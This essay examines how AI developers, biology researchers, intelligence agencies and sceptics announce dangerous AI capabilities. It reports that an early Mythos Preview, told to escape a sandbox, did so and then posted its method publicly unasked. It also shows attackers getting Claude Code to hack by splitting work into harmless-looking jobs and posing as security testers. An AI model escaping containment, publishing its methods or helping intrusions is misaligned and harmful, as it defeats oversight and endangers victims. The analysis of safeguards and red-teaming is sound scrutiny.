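On 2 June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced access for about 150 more organisations, in industries such as power, water and healthcare. Anthropic wrote that releasing such a model to everyone would require very strong safeguards that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built.

One week later Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public, saying its safeguards were robust enough for release. It said that separate AI systems, called classifiers, screen for requests about hacking, biology or chemistry and pass them to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. This happened in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions. When nobody tried to bypass them, the classifiers kept Fable 5 from making any progress in hacking tests. Glasswing partners received Claude Mythos 5, the same model without the hacking safeguards.

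Anthropic had also paid outsiders to attack the safeguards. In more than 1,000 hours, they found no universal jailbreak, a trick that defeats the safeguards on almost any request. However, AISI made progress towards one in a short test. Testing on that scale must have been well under way by 2 June. "Yet to develop" may have meant "not finished", but a reader of that statement would hardly have expected a public release within days.

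The timing of the release also gave sceptics a reason for doubt. Anthropic had confidentially filed to sell shares to the public just over a week earlier, as Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*. Dianne Na Penn, a product manager, told Nolan that the company was releasing Fable 5 because it had more confidence in its safeguards, though she conceded that the safeguards would block some harmless requests at first. The test results support her explanation, but they can't rule out that the share sale influenced the date.

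Anthropic has since widened access. From August, businesses could scan their own code with Mythos 5 through a tool that lists flaws and suggests patches but does not let them ask the model for an exploit. In October, Anthropic introduced three levels of access for security professionals, depending on the work they do.

### How other developers announced similar abilities

OpenAI had raised the alarm over GPT-2, but in 2026 it was much calmer. In February it classified GPT-5.3-Codex as its first model with "high capability" in cybersecurity under its risk rules, the Preparedness Framework. In April it offered a version of GPT-5.4 for security work to people who passed identity checks, CyberScoop reported. OpenAI also made GPT-5.5 generally available, with different limits for different users. If an ordinary user asks for an exploit for a known flaw, the model refuses or a filter blocks the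 request. Approved security workers can get help with the same task through OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber programme.

OpenAI groups much of this work under the name Daybreak. In June it expanded the programme so that security companies could build GPT-5.5 into the products they sell, according to Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026). It gave a more permissive model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, only to trusted defenders. OpenAI reported that this model scored 85.6 per cent on CyberGym, against 81.8 per cent for ordinary GPT-5.5. The claim is modest, but the evidence for it is weak because CyberGym is probably nearly saturated at that level.

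Both companies ended up offering a public model with limits and a freer one for approved defenders, but they announced them very differently. Anthropic described a turning point for the whole field and illustrated it with real security flaws, while OpenAI presented a series of products with access rules. Anthropic's approach runs a greater risk of hype, but OpenAI's could leave people unaware that anything important has changed, even though GPT-5.5 scored within two points of Mythos Preview on the same test.

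Google reports on dangerous abilities under its Frontier Safety Framework, which defines levels of ability in advance and links them to safeguards. These reports mainly cover whether a model has reached one of those levels. This leaves less room for dramatic examples, but the approach depends on Google having chosen sensible levels and good tests.

The Chinese company Moonshot had fewer options with Kimi K3.1 Pro because it planned to let anyone download the model. Once people have their own copies, a developer can't restrict access or add a filter. Moonshot therefore tried to weaken the model's hacking ability by removing material about cyberattacks from the training data. In October 2026 it announced that it had reduced that ability.

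A claim that a model is worse at hacking means little unless the developer says which model it was compared with. A model can be worse at hacking than an unreleased version of itself and still be much better than the model it replaces. Defenders mainly need to know how it compares with the older public model.

Developers sometimes also announce embarrassing news. Anthropic's system card describes a test in which a simulated user told an early version of Mythos Preview to escape from a sandbox and send a message to the researcher in charge. The model did both, then posted details of its method on obscure public websites without being asked. In the summer of 2026, developers disclosed further cases in which models under test had reached real outside systems. Such admissions are easier to believe than boasts because they make the company look bad, though an account of a dangerous escape can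 also advertise a model's power.

### Lead time and its limits

The best argument for warning early is that repairs take time, so defenders who learn about a new hacking capability on the day attackers get it start weeks behind. Software makers needed two weeks on average to patch a serious flaw that Mythos Preview had found, and users then had to install the patch. Some volunteer maintainers were so busy that they asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly.

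Publishing the details of an unpatched flaw would make attackers' work even easier. Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026) reports that Mythos built eight working exploits from 18 Firefox patches, and that its Windows exploits cost about $2,000 each. A patch only hints at the flaw it fixes, so a full report would be even more useful to an attacker with a similar model.

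Saying nothing would also have misled people. Companies would have planned their defences around the weaker models they could see, while Anthropic knew of thousands of probable flaws in the software those companies relied on. The news would probably have come out anyway, given how the March leak happened.

The main objection is that rivals soon catch up, so restricting one model achieves little. OpenAI knew of five copies of GPT-2 within months. In June 2026, Axios reported that some open-source models were already finding bugs about as well as Mythos and GPT-5.5-Cyber. Anthropic expected many companies to have comparable models within six to 12 months. Glasswing had reached only about 200 organisations, while Anthropic thought hundreds of thousands of organisations and researchers would probably need such tools. A small firm outside the programme could face attackers with similar tools before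 it had access to any.

The laboratories reply that even a few months are valuable. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes the restriction as a "window of time" in which defenders could fix flaws before attackers had similar models. A small firm without access to the model also benefits if its software supplier is in the programme, because it receives the supplier's patches. The Axios report also concerns finding bugs, whereas Cheng and colleagues explain that Anthropic worried most about the model's skill at turning flaws into complete attacks, so a rival that matches it at finding bugs may still lag in building attacks.

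This reply is stronger for hacking than it was for fake news, because a software flaw that someone fixes during the delay stays fixed, even after every attacker has a similar model. In 2019 people could use the delay to study GPT-2 and build imperfect detectors, but they couldn't make readers immune to fake news. The delay still helps only to the extent that people fix flaws during it, and by late May 2026 software makers had patched only a small share of the flaws that Anthropic had reported.

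Even if a laboratory withholds some details to give defenders lead time, it could publish figures on failed searches and human help on the day of its warning, because they are of little use to attackers.

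## Biology researchers: publish the finding, restrict the method

Coordinated disclosure works for software because researchers can delay publication until the flaw is fixed. Biology often has no such fix. A vaccine is the closest equivalent, but it takes months or years to develop, many people never get it, and a published method stays usable in the meantime.

Some biologists have tried publishing a dangerous finding, so that others can prepare, while showing the method only to people with a good reason to see it. The best-known early attempt failed within months, partly because nobody had the job of deciding who qualified.

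### The H5N1 papers of 2011 and 2012

H5N1 is a bird flu virus that has killed about half of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely spreads between people. In 2011 two teams funded by the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) made versions that could spread between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. Ron Fouchier led one at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka led the other at the University of Wisconsin.

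In December 2011 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), which advises the American government on research that people could misuse, asked both teams to publish their conclusions without the experimental details. Butler and Ledford's *Biosecurity Board Recommends Publication of Mutant-Flu Studies* reports that the board feared terrorists might use the details. The board also feared that more laboratories would start working on the viruses, making an accidental release more likely. The advice was not binding, but CIDRAP's *NSABB reverses recommendation on H5N1 studies* reports that NIH agreed with it and that the journals *Science* and *Nature* held the papers back.

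Fouchier, Kawaoka and many other scientists objected. Kawaoka pointed out that his virus had not killed any ferrets and was no more dangerous than the fairly mild pandemic strain of 2009. Supporters of publication also argued that the details would help protect people, because laboratories testing samples from infected birds could watch for the mutations that had made the virus spread.

The board's plan was also hard to carry out, because the people who needed the details worked in many countries and no organisation had a system for checking who they were. In February 2012 the World Health Organization convened a panel, mostly of flu specialists, which doubted that anyone could build such a system quickly enough. The medical news site MDedge reports that the panel supported full publication. Flu specialists had a professional interest in full publication, but their practical objection was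 sound.

At the end of March the board reversed its advice after reading revised versions of both papers. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) records a unanimous vote to publish Kawaoka's paper in full and a vote of 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's after further revision. NIH attributed the change to the clearer revised papers, the views of flu experts, unpublished data on the disease, and security information. The board now thought the results were directly useful for tracking the virus and would not immediately enable misuse. Both papers appeared in full by the end of June.

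The board was judging different papers on different evidence when it reversed its position, so the reversal doesn't prove that the December warning was hype. But some of the earlier alarm went too far. In November 2011, Fouchier called his virus probably one of the most dangerous that anyone could make. His team later reported in the published paper that none of the ferrets that caught the virus through the air died.

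Readers could check that once the paper was out, but they had to trust the board on the unpublished data and the security information. Six of the board's 18 voting members still opposed publishing Fouchier's paper, which suggests that even the full evidence left room for doubt.

### The 40,000 toxic molecules

In 2022 Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a company that uses AI to look for new medicines, reported that its program MegaSyn had generated 40,000 molecules that met its researchers' chosen threshold for toxicity in under six hours, according to Tech Brew (2022). The researchers had altered the program to favour toxic molecules after a conference asked the company to speak about how people might misuse such AI. The results included VX and other known nerve agents, as well as new molecules that the software rated as even more toxic.

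The 40,000 figure is a count of computer predictions. *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (Urbina, Lentzos and Invernizzi, 2022) describes a computer exercise in which nobody made the molecules or tested them on anything living. The team did not work out how to make them, which is a large part of the difficulty of producing a chemical weapon. The count also depends on choices that have little to do with how dangerous the molecules are. A stricter threshold would have lowered it, and running the program for longer would probably have raised it.

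The best evidence that the predictions are meaningful is that the program produced VX itself. Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons* reports that the researchers asked for substances similar to VX without giving the program its exact structure. At least some of the 40,000 molecules would therefore be deadly if someone made them. But the company had already used MegaSyn to look for medicines that act on the same target in the body as VX, so the result is weaker evidence about other kinds of poison. It also doesn't show that the new molecules would be toxic.

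The finding is also hard to separate from the method in this case, because the researchers gave an ordinary drug-discovery program the opposite goal, and anyone who reads the headline learns that much. In Bostrom's terms this is an idea hazard, and leaving out the new molecules removes only part of the risk. Filippa Lentzos, a co-author, thought the work could be a "useful springboard for policy development". That is a fair reason to publish a warning, as long as policymakers understand that the molecules existed only on a computer.

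### AI-redesigned proteins and DNA screening

A team led by Microsoft followed the software rule much more closely, because the weakness it found was in software. Companies that make DNA to order use screening programs to check orders for genes that encode toxins or other dangerous proteins. AI design tools can propose altered versions of a known protein that might still work, and the team wanted to know whether the screening programs would recognise them.

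In a small test in 2023, Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, worked with his colleague Bruce Wittmann and the biochemist David Baker to produce altered versions of ricin, a plant toxin, and sent the sequences to four DNA companies. The Tech (2025), MIT's student newspaper, reports that virtually all of the potentially harmful sequences passed the companies' screening. The three scientists took their paper to a workshop that October, where Greg McKelvey, then the biosecurity lead at the US National Security Council, told them they probably didn't want to distribute it.

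The team instead warned the screening firms privately, helped them develop a fix and published afterwards. *The Paraphrase Project*, a page on Horvitz's website, dates the internal report to 27 October 2023. The weakness became public 23 months later, on 2 October 2025, when *Science* published *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, 2025). That delay was almost eight times the 90 days that Project Zero then allowed software makers.

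Before the fix, thousands of altered sequences got past the screening programs. After it, the programs caught 97 per cent of the most dangerous sequences, according to the engineering news site GlobalSpec. Comparing that figure with the 2023 test, in which virtually all sequences passed screening, doesn't show how much the programs improved. The 2023 test covered a single toxin, while the 97 per cent covers only the most worrying sequences in a later, broader trial.

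The remaining 3 per cent is also hard to interpret. An attacker needs only one sequence to get through, but the protein it encodes would have to work. The sequences were computer predictions, so nobody knows how many of the proteins would be harmful. The fix may not help with every future protein. One outside expert quoted by the Science Media Centre noted that the programs look for known proteins of concern, and that predicting which entirely new proteins would be dangerous is still a significant challenge.

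Some of the paper's authors worked for companies that make DNA or supply screening software. Their agreement that the programs had failed is good evidence, for the same reason that AMD's confirmation of its own flaws was. Their assurance about the fix is weaker evidence, since those companies would like customers to believe that their screening now works.

The team published the weakness and the improvement but kept the altered sequences and some of the code out of the paper. It gave them to the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit organisation that sorts the material into tiers by how dangerous it is. Researchers who want access must tell IBBIS who they are, where they work and what they plan to do. If IBBIS approves a researcher's request, they sign an agreement restricting how they use and share the material. IBBIS can also release material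 that is no longer dangerous.

An arrangement like this, which the flu researchers lacked in 2012, lets an independent scientist examine the evidence behind the detection rates without making it public. The public still has to trust IBBIS to choose well who gets access, and a capable researcher at a little-known institution may find it harder to get approval.

The team could wait for a fix because an attacker who wants to turn a digital design into a protein usually needs someone to make the DNA. *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders*, a companion paper, calls DNA synthesis a "key choke point" for this reason. Updating the screening programs made it harder to order the gene for an altered toxin, but it would not have helped if the team had found an easier way to extract ricin from plants.

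### The disputed discovery of September 2026

A claim about AI and biology can be hard to check even when there is nothing dangerous to hide. On 23 September 2026, Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* announced that Claude had "autonomously discovered" the enzyme system with "only high-level direction from our scientists". CRISPR is a bacterial defence system that scientists turned into a gene-editing tool. Biologists first noticed it as an odd series of repeats in bacterial DNA.

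Claude's find was also a series of repeats, this time in viruses that infect bacteria. The repeats sit beside the gene for a reverse transcriptase, an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA, and Anthropic named the system ART. *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic's scientists asked Claude to find new reverse transcriptase systems in a huge protein database, and that AI agents then worked for 21.5 hours without human input and produced 19 reports. One agent, while reading the DNA beside an unusual enzyme, noted that it could see the repeats "by eye".

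Nobody yet knows what ART does. Anthropic's scientists found that the virus copies the repeats into short pieces of RNA, but they had not shown that the enzyme was active or could edit genes. Some biologists therefore objected to the word "discovery". Newsroom America's *Biologists Push Back on Anthropic's Claim* (2026) reports one biologist's widely shared argument that finding a strange cluster of genes and repeats is often the easy part, and that the real discovery is working out what it does.

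Anthropic also claimed that ART was new and that Claude had found it largely alone. Either claim could be true without the other, because Claude might have found, without help, something that another team already knew, or people might have guided it step by step to something new.

Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, disputed the claim that ART was new. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Ran a Biology Lab for Months* (2026) reports that his team came across the enzymes in 2022, nicknamed them "jumbotrons" and had known about the repeats for more than a year, but had not published. Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026) reports that Mestre told CNN, "It is essentially the same finding." Seth Shipman, a bioengineer at the Gladstone Institutes in San Francisco, also said many researchers knew about these systems.

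Anthropic answered that it was "not aware of any previously published work describing the ART system". That may well be true, but it doesn't contradict Mestre, whose work was unpublished. Dated drafts from Copenhagen could show who noticed the repeats first, but as of mid-October outsiders could not compare them with Anthropic's work.

Those drafts would not show how much Claude did by itself. *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, by Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues, points to transcripts of the agents' sessions for that. Transcripts are the right kind of evidence because they can show whether a person drew Claude's attention to the repeats. But people still chose the type of enzyme and read the final reports. Bot Mutiny notes that in the later analysis, Anthropic's scientists directed the work while Claude wrote and ran the code. Dario Amodei,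 Anthropic's chief executive, said that Claude had found the system "mostly, though not entirely", which fits that account better than "autonomously discovered" does.

The announcement attracted so much attention mainly because of how much Claude did alone. Bassi (2026), in *Anthropic Says Its A.I. Discovered a New Enzyme System*, called the work a major advance because the AI had made the discovery mostly on its own. But Ilya Finkelstein of the University of Texas at Austin said that such systems are good at "grunt work" when experts direct them, and pointed out that four of the six authors were senior molecular biologists.

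Both claims would be false if Claude had learned about the repeats from the Copenhagen team, which had shared unpublished work with it. Anthropic denied this, saying that Claude was not trained on users' conversations and that its biology team could not see them. Mestre did not accuse Anthropic of deliberately taking his work, and said he couldn't prove that it had. He thought a likelier explanation was that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. The two teams may also have found the same pattern independently, since they were studying the same family of enzymes.

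No public evidence contradicts Anthropic's denial, but the session transcripts can't confirm it because they cover only the search, not what Claude had learned in training. Mestre said he would stop using Claude anyway.

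## Governments: warn on authority

Intelligence agencies often show their evidence to nobody outside government, so the public has to decide whether to believe a warning based on who gave it. Biology researchers, by contrast, can show dangerous evidence to an outside body such as IBBIS.

### Why agencies withhold their evidence

Government agencies see things that companies and academics can't. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) is part of GCHQ, the country's electronic intelligence agency. *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion* comes from an NCSC unit that combines classified intelligence with industry knowledge, academic work and public sources. If the NCSC published an intercepted message, the sender would find another way to communicate, and the NCSC would have less evidence for its next warning. Victims also report break-ins in confidence, and fewer would do so if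 the details became public.

Most people who read a government warning couldn't judge the proof even if it were published. A hospital manager needs to know which systems to take offline, and an exploit wouldn't help with that. Advice also needs less proof when it takes little effort to follow and is useful even if the warning is wrong, just as people take an umbrella on a forecaster's word. But forecasts are easier to check than these warnings, because they give a percentage and everyone finds out the next day whether it rained.

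### The Five Eyes statement of June 2026

The Five Eyes is an intelligence alliance of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US. On 22 June 2026, six leaders of its members' cyber security agencies signed a joint statement to business leaders. They wrote that AI was making attacks faster, larger and more sophisticated, opening them to less skilled people, and shortening the time between the discovery of a flaw and its use in an attack (Five Eyes cyber security agencies, 2026). They forecast that the most advanced models would exceed "current industry expectations" and fundamentally transform both attack and defence, on a timeline of months rather than years.

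The agencies cited no evidence for any of this. They named no model, attack or source, and gave no figures.

The agencies also stated no probability. They wrote that models "are anticipated" to exceed expectations, without saying who anticipated this or how sure they were. The date is vague too, since a matter of months could mean 18 months, which is more than a year. They also didn't make clear whose expectations they meant. Anthropic already expected many companies to have models comparable to Mythos Preview within six to 12 months, so predicting that models will exceed Anthropic's expectations would be dramatic, while predicting that they will exceed an average bank's would be fairly safe. The agencies described no event that would show the transformation had happened, so the forecast would be very hard to prove wrong.

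The requests were much clearer than the forecast. The agencies asked organisations to do five things:

- connect fewer systems to the internet and to each other
- install patches faster
- deal with old systems that no longer receive support
- limit who can reach critical systems, and review that list regularly
- rehearse the response to a break-in

They also urged organisations to use AI in their own defence. They acknowledged that the five actions "are not new". A firm that took all of them would benefit even if the forecast was wrong, which is a good but partial defence of the statement. Organisations already had the advice, so the agencies added only urgency. A hospital choosing between faster patching and a new medical scanner would want to know how likely the danger is and when to expect it.

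### How intelligence bodies express probability

British and American intelligence analysts use standard scales that tie ordinary words for likelihood to approximate percentages. The British scale is the "probability yardstick" from the government's Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment, and the American one is in Intelligence Community Directive 203.

| UK term | Meaning | US term | Meaning |
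|---|---|---|---|
| Remote chance | up to 5% | Almost no chance | 1–5% |
| Highly unlikely | 10–20% | Very unlikely | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | 25–35% | Unlikely | 20–45% |
| Realistic possibility | 40–50% | Roughly even chance | 45–55% |
| Likely | 55–75% | Likely | 55–80% |
| Highly likely | 80–90% | Very likely | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | 95% or more | Almost certain | 95–99% |

Analysts in both countries can also rate their confidence as low, moderate or high. This rating describes the quality of the evidence and reasoning behind a judgement, not how likely the event is. An analyst who has examined a coin can say with high confidence that it has a 50 per cent chance of landing heads. An analyst with one unreliable informant might call an attack likely, but with low confidence. Under the American directive, analysts must not put a likelihood and a confidence level in the same sentence, because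 readers confuse them.

The NCSC, whose chief executive signed the June statement, often uses this language. In a 2025 assessment, the NCSC judged it "highly likely" that the spread of AI tools would enable more states and other groups to break into computers. Its *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), part of its annual review, calls AI "unlikely" to fundamentally change hostile groups' goals but "highly likely" to make the groups faster and more efficient.

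A probability is of little use if the event it describes is vague. The 2025 assessment also judged that keeping pace with advanced AI would "almost certainly be critical" to security over the next decade. Nobody could check that judgement in 2035 without first agreeing on what "critical" means.

The joint statement may have left out probabilities partly because the scales differ. An American analyst can call something with a 44 per cent chance "unlikely", but for a British analyst that is a "realistic possibility". The agencies could have avoided the problem by printing percentages. With an invented event and invented numbers, "The timeline is not years, it is months" might have become:

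> It is likely (55–75 per cent) that by 22 June 2027 criminals will have used freely downloadable AI models to break into at least ten organisations, with no human help beyond choosing the target. We have moderate confidence because tests show that models have most of the necessary skills, but we have seen few such attacks.

This version exposes no source and is less frightening than the original. A year later, readers could compare it with the attacks victims had reported.

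### What the agencies reported in late 2026

An earlier warning from the NCSC was easier to check. Its chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, told organisations to prepare for a "patch wave", a rush of software updates as AI tools uncovered old flaws, according to The Record. By 22 September software makers had been issuing patches at record rates for months, as he had warned, but nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*).

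On 3 November the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, warned of a "real prospect of an unprecedented rise" in cyber incidents in the coming months. "Real prospect" isn't on the British scale, so it could mean anything from a modest chance to a strong one. Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months*, reports that officials cited the surge in patches as evidence. Linux developers alone had patched more than a thousand flaws in a month. But patches show only that somebody is finding flaws, not that attackers are using them, and each patch leaves attackers with fewer flaws to use.

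Three weeks later, on 24 November, the NCSC published *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, a blog post in which three of its staff described "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI. The attackers were using "agentic offensive frameworks", programs that let an AI model carry out much of an attack by itself. Security testers had built such programs to probe their clients' defences, but attackers were running them on cheap open models or on illegally resold access to commercial ones.

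*UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) also quotes those making the claim as saying that "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel". They thought good security practice could prevent nearly everything the NCSC had seen. They still credited the tools with "an uplift in capability", because the tools work faster than people, search more thoroughly and cost little to run. These statements are compatible because a tool can help attackers exploit familiar weaknesses in more systems without finding new ones.

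This warning is better than the June statement because it covers attacks that have happened, gives a starting date and names six of the tools. But it gives no numbers, so "marked" could mean a rise of 20 per cent or a tenfold one. It also describes the tools as noisy and therefore easy to detect, which is reassuring, but the attacks the NCSC sees may be cruder than the ones it misses.

The details also differ from what the June statement led readers to expect. It stressed new flaws and the shrinking time to patch them, whereas the November post described attackers finding unprotected connections between programs and forgotten keys, which a company can have even after installing every patch.

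The American warning followed on 5 December. The FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026) describes campaigns since at least October against organisations worldwide, including governments and police forces. "Super intelligence" usually means AI far more capable than any human, so a reader who sees only the title could easily think the warning is about such a system. The FBI used the term for AI in general. Skinner (2026), in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*, explains that an executive order required the wording.

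The FBI published far more evidence than the Five Eyes agencies had. It listed about 100 network addresses that the attackers had used, and described traces of ARTEX, the most prominent of the attack tools. Some ARTEX traffic carries a label containing the word "artex", though attackers can change it. The FBI advised companies that find a match to check it before blocking the address, because cloud companies reassign addresses and an innocent customer may now have it.

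These traces are good evidence that the campaigns were real, but they can't show how large the problem is. The FBI did not name the victims or culprits, or say how many attacks it knew of. A match shows only that someone used the same server. To tell whether AI ran the attack, a company would have to look at behaviour, such as how quickly the attacker corrected failed requests. Even so, the FBI gave outsiders a warning they could use and partly check, without naming its sources.

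### Agencies that publish their tests

A government warning adds to the evidence only if the government has evidence of its own. *A new frontier in artificial intelligence*, from New Zealand's NCSC, states that Mythos "has already found thousands of serious vulnerabilities". That was Anthropic's estimate, which the agency repeated as fact. Anyone who heard it from both might think two sources had confirmed it.

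The British government cited a more independent source when it wrote to business leaders in April 2026. Wired-Gov's *Government issues open letter to business leaders outlining AI cyber threats* (2026) refers to the AI Security Institute's (AISI) own analysis of Mythos. AISI reports the number of attempts as well as the successes. For example, a later version of Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts.

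Readers can do much more with this kind of evidence, as AISI's test of December 2026 shows. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) introduces Zero Energy, a simulated company network with stronger defences than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted way in. The scores come from *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*, a news report by the IT firm KBY Technologies. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra solved Zero Energy in all 12 runs, at a median cost of $168. GPT-6 Astra solved it in all 11 runs that finished, at a median cost of $429, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it.

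A reader can use these numbers to work out how much luck might have mattered. A model that succeeded 78 per cent of the time would succeed in 12 runs in a row only about once in 20 tries, so GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate on this range is probably above 78 per cent.

AISI also published the test's weaknesses. Nobody was defending the network, which was smaller than most company networks and had no cloud systems or real users. A configuration error gave the models more initial access than AISI intended. OpenAI's usual safeguards against hacking were switched off. AISI concluded that the results don't show whether a model could avoid detection or cause harm in a live network.

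The NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* appeared the same day and gave advice based on the results, such as patching internet-facing systems within hours. The NCSC warned against reading the test as proof that AI could reliably break into any well-defended organisation, but judged it "possible – perhaps likely" that the latest models could break into some British company networks. That claim goes further than the test, and the phrase covers two steps of the official scale. But because AISI had published its results, readers could distinguish the NCSC's own view from the test evidence.

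The American counterpart to AISI is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. In September 2025 it published a comparison of American models and models from the Chinese company DeepSeek on 19 tests, including the scores and its methods. Readers who distrusted an American agency's view of a Chinese rival could at least examine the scores.

Publishing methods does not make a test easy to repeat. To check the Zero Energy results, an outsider would need the range and versions of OpenAI's models without safeguards. Readers still have to trust that AISI ran the test honestly, but they don't also have to trust its interpretation.

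### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Businesses can ignore a warning, but governments can also give orders. The US government gave Anthropic one on 12 June 2026, three days after the company released Claude Fable 5. Anthropic said the order required it to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone who was not an American national, including foreigners living in the United States. The company shut both models down worldwide, presumably because it couldn't reliably tell which users were American.

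The government did not publish the order, the reason for it or its legal basis, so the public heard about it mainly from Anthropic, the company that received it. Anthropic said the order cited "national security authorities" and concerned reported ways to get around the models' safeguards. The company called the weaknesses minor and said other companies' models shared them. It also said the evidence it had received was verbal.

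Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* sets out the probable legal basis. Media reports named Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick as the directive's sender. A 2018 law allows his department to tell a company privately, by letter, that it needs a licence for exports that might contribute to weapons of mass destruction. The department regularly sends such letters to American firms that sell chips and chip-making equipment to China, and does not publish them. But those letters concern particular customers, and an order covering every foreigner was unprecedented.

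The government still has a reasonable case. If officials believed that a foreign power could get past the safeguards on one of the world's best hacking models, each day of public argument would have added to the risk. Publishing the method would have spread it. Anthropic also had a strong interest in calling the problem minor, since it had just filed to sell shares. Anthropic's own safety testing hadn't ruled out a serious bypass, because AISI had made progress towards one in a short test.

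The government's secrecy towards the public is easier to defend than its secrecy towards Anthropic. In coordinated disclosure, the maker gets the full technical details, but Anthropic says it had to act on a spoken summary. A bypass would also not obviously explain the order against Mythos 5, since Glasswing partners were already using that model without the hacking safeguards. The government may have had another reason, but outsiders could not know.

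The silence encouraged some observers to suspect that the government was singling out Anthropic, which the Department of War had labelled a supply chain risk in February. The order also seemed inconsistent with the administration's boasts about removing restrictions on AI, but neither the label nor this inconsistency shows that the danger was invented.

Access to the models returned on 1 July, after 19 days. That alone doesn't show who was right. The government might have lifted the order because Anthropic had strengthened its safeguards, or because officials had decided the danger was small after all.

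Just Security argued that the Commerce Department could end the speculation by explaining the nature of the threat, what Anthropic had to do about it and whether other companies' models were likely to have the same weakness. It could do so without describing the bypass. The department was well placed to settle the last point, because CAISI could have tried the method on several companies' models and published only how often it worked.

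## Sceptics: treat an unproved claim as marketing

AI companies, unlike intelligence agencies, sell the technology they warn about. Sceptics therefore treat a company's claim that its model is dangerous as marketing until someone outside the company can confirm it.

### Why sceptics distrust the companies

A developer profits from seeming powerful. If its model can break into a government agency, customers may reason that it can also handle their ordinary programming. Alarm can also help it politically. In November 2025 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Anthropic of "scaring everyone with dubious studies" so that governments would regulate open-source models out of existence. The technology news site The Stack reports that he also told US senator Chris Murphy that he was being played by people who wanted "regulatory capture", in which companies get the rules they want from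 the people who are supposed to restrain them.

Outsiders can rarely check such claims, because the company holds the model, the usage records and the list of failed attempts. Journalists often repeat the claims anyway. Schneier complained in June 2026 that many outlets had "uncritically parroted" what Anthropic said about Mythos Preview. Newport quotes the commentator Mo Bitar, who compared Anthropic's launches to Apple's yearly iPhone releases, with "existential dread" as the product.

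Sceptics have also been right before. In 2024 Jason Clinton, then Anthropic's security chief, claimed the company's Opus model could find complex vulnerabilities in source code with "trivial prompting". The security researcher Sean Heelan examined Clinton's example and pointed out that the model had apparently invented both the bug and the patch. Clinton replied that he had written for a "broad, non-expert audience".

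In April 2025, *Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race* (Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues) attributed about 80 per cent of ransomware attacks to AI. Ransomware is software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Two of the paper's four authors worked for a security company. Critics complained that nobody could tell how the authors knew AI was involved, according to Techzine's *Report on AI-driven ransomware gave misleading picture*. Some of the malware cited in the paper had been inactive for years. The British-based security researcher Kevin Beaumont was among the harshest critics, and MIT's business school withdrew the paper, according to TechRadar's *Well, that is awkward*.

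### The espionage report of November 2025

On 13 November 2025 Anthropic announced that it had stopped a spying campaign in which AI did most of the hacking. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group that Anthropic named GTG-1002. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, against about 30 technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of break-ins. It detected the activity in mid-September and over the next ten days banned the accounts and alerted victims and the authorities.

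The attackers built a program that split each attack into small jobs and passed them to several copies of Claude. Each job looked harmless by itself. The attackers also told Claude that they worked for cybersecurity firms and were testing defences.

A person then gave Claude a target. Claude scanned the target's systems, looked for a vulnerability, and wrote and tested an exploit. In Anthropic's example, this took one to four hours. A person then spent two to ten minutes reviewing the result and approving the attack. Claude then broke in, collected passwords and tried them on other machines. In a second example, Claude spent two to six hours copying a database and sorting the contents by their value to a spy. A person needed five to 20 minutes to review its work and approve what to steal.

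Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the "tactical work". In a shorter post with the same title, Anthropic wrote that people stepped in at perhaps four to six critical points in each campaign. It believed this was the first documented large-scale cyberattack carried out without substantial human intervention.

### What the critics found missing

Beaumont objected that the report had "no indicators of compromise" and that existing defences could already detect the techniques. CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* quotes him as saying the report contained nothing defenders could act on. Anthropic itself had written that the attackers relied overwhelmingly on open-source tools, such as network scanners and password crackers, but it did not name any.

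With the attackers' network addresses, an organisation might have discovered a break-in that Anthropic didn't know about, and with fingerprints of the attackers' files, it could have searched its computers for copies. A security firm that recognised a server from an earlier case could have supported or disputed the link to China. Each match would also have been evidence of the campaign from someone other than Anthropic.

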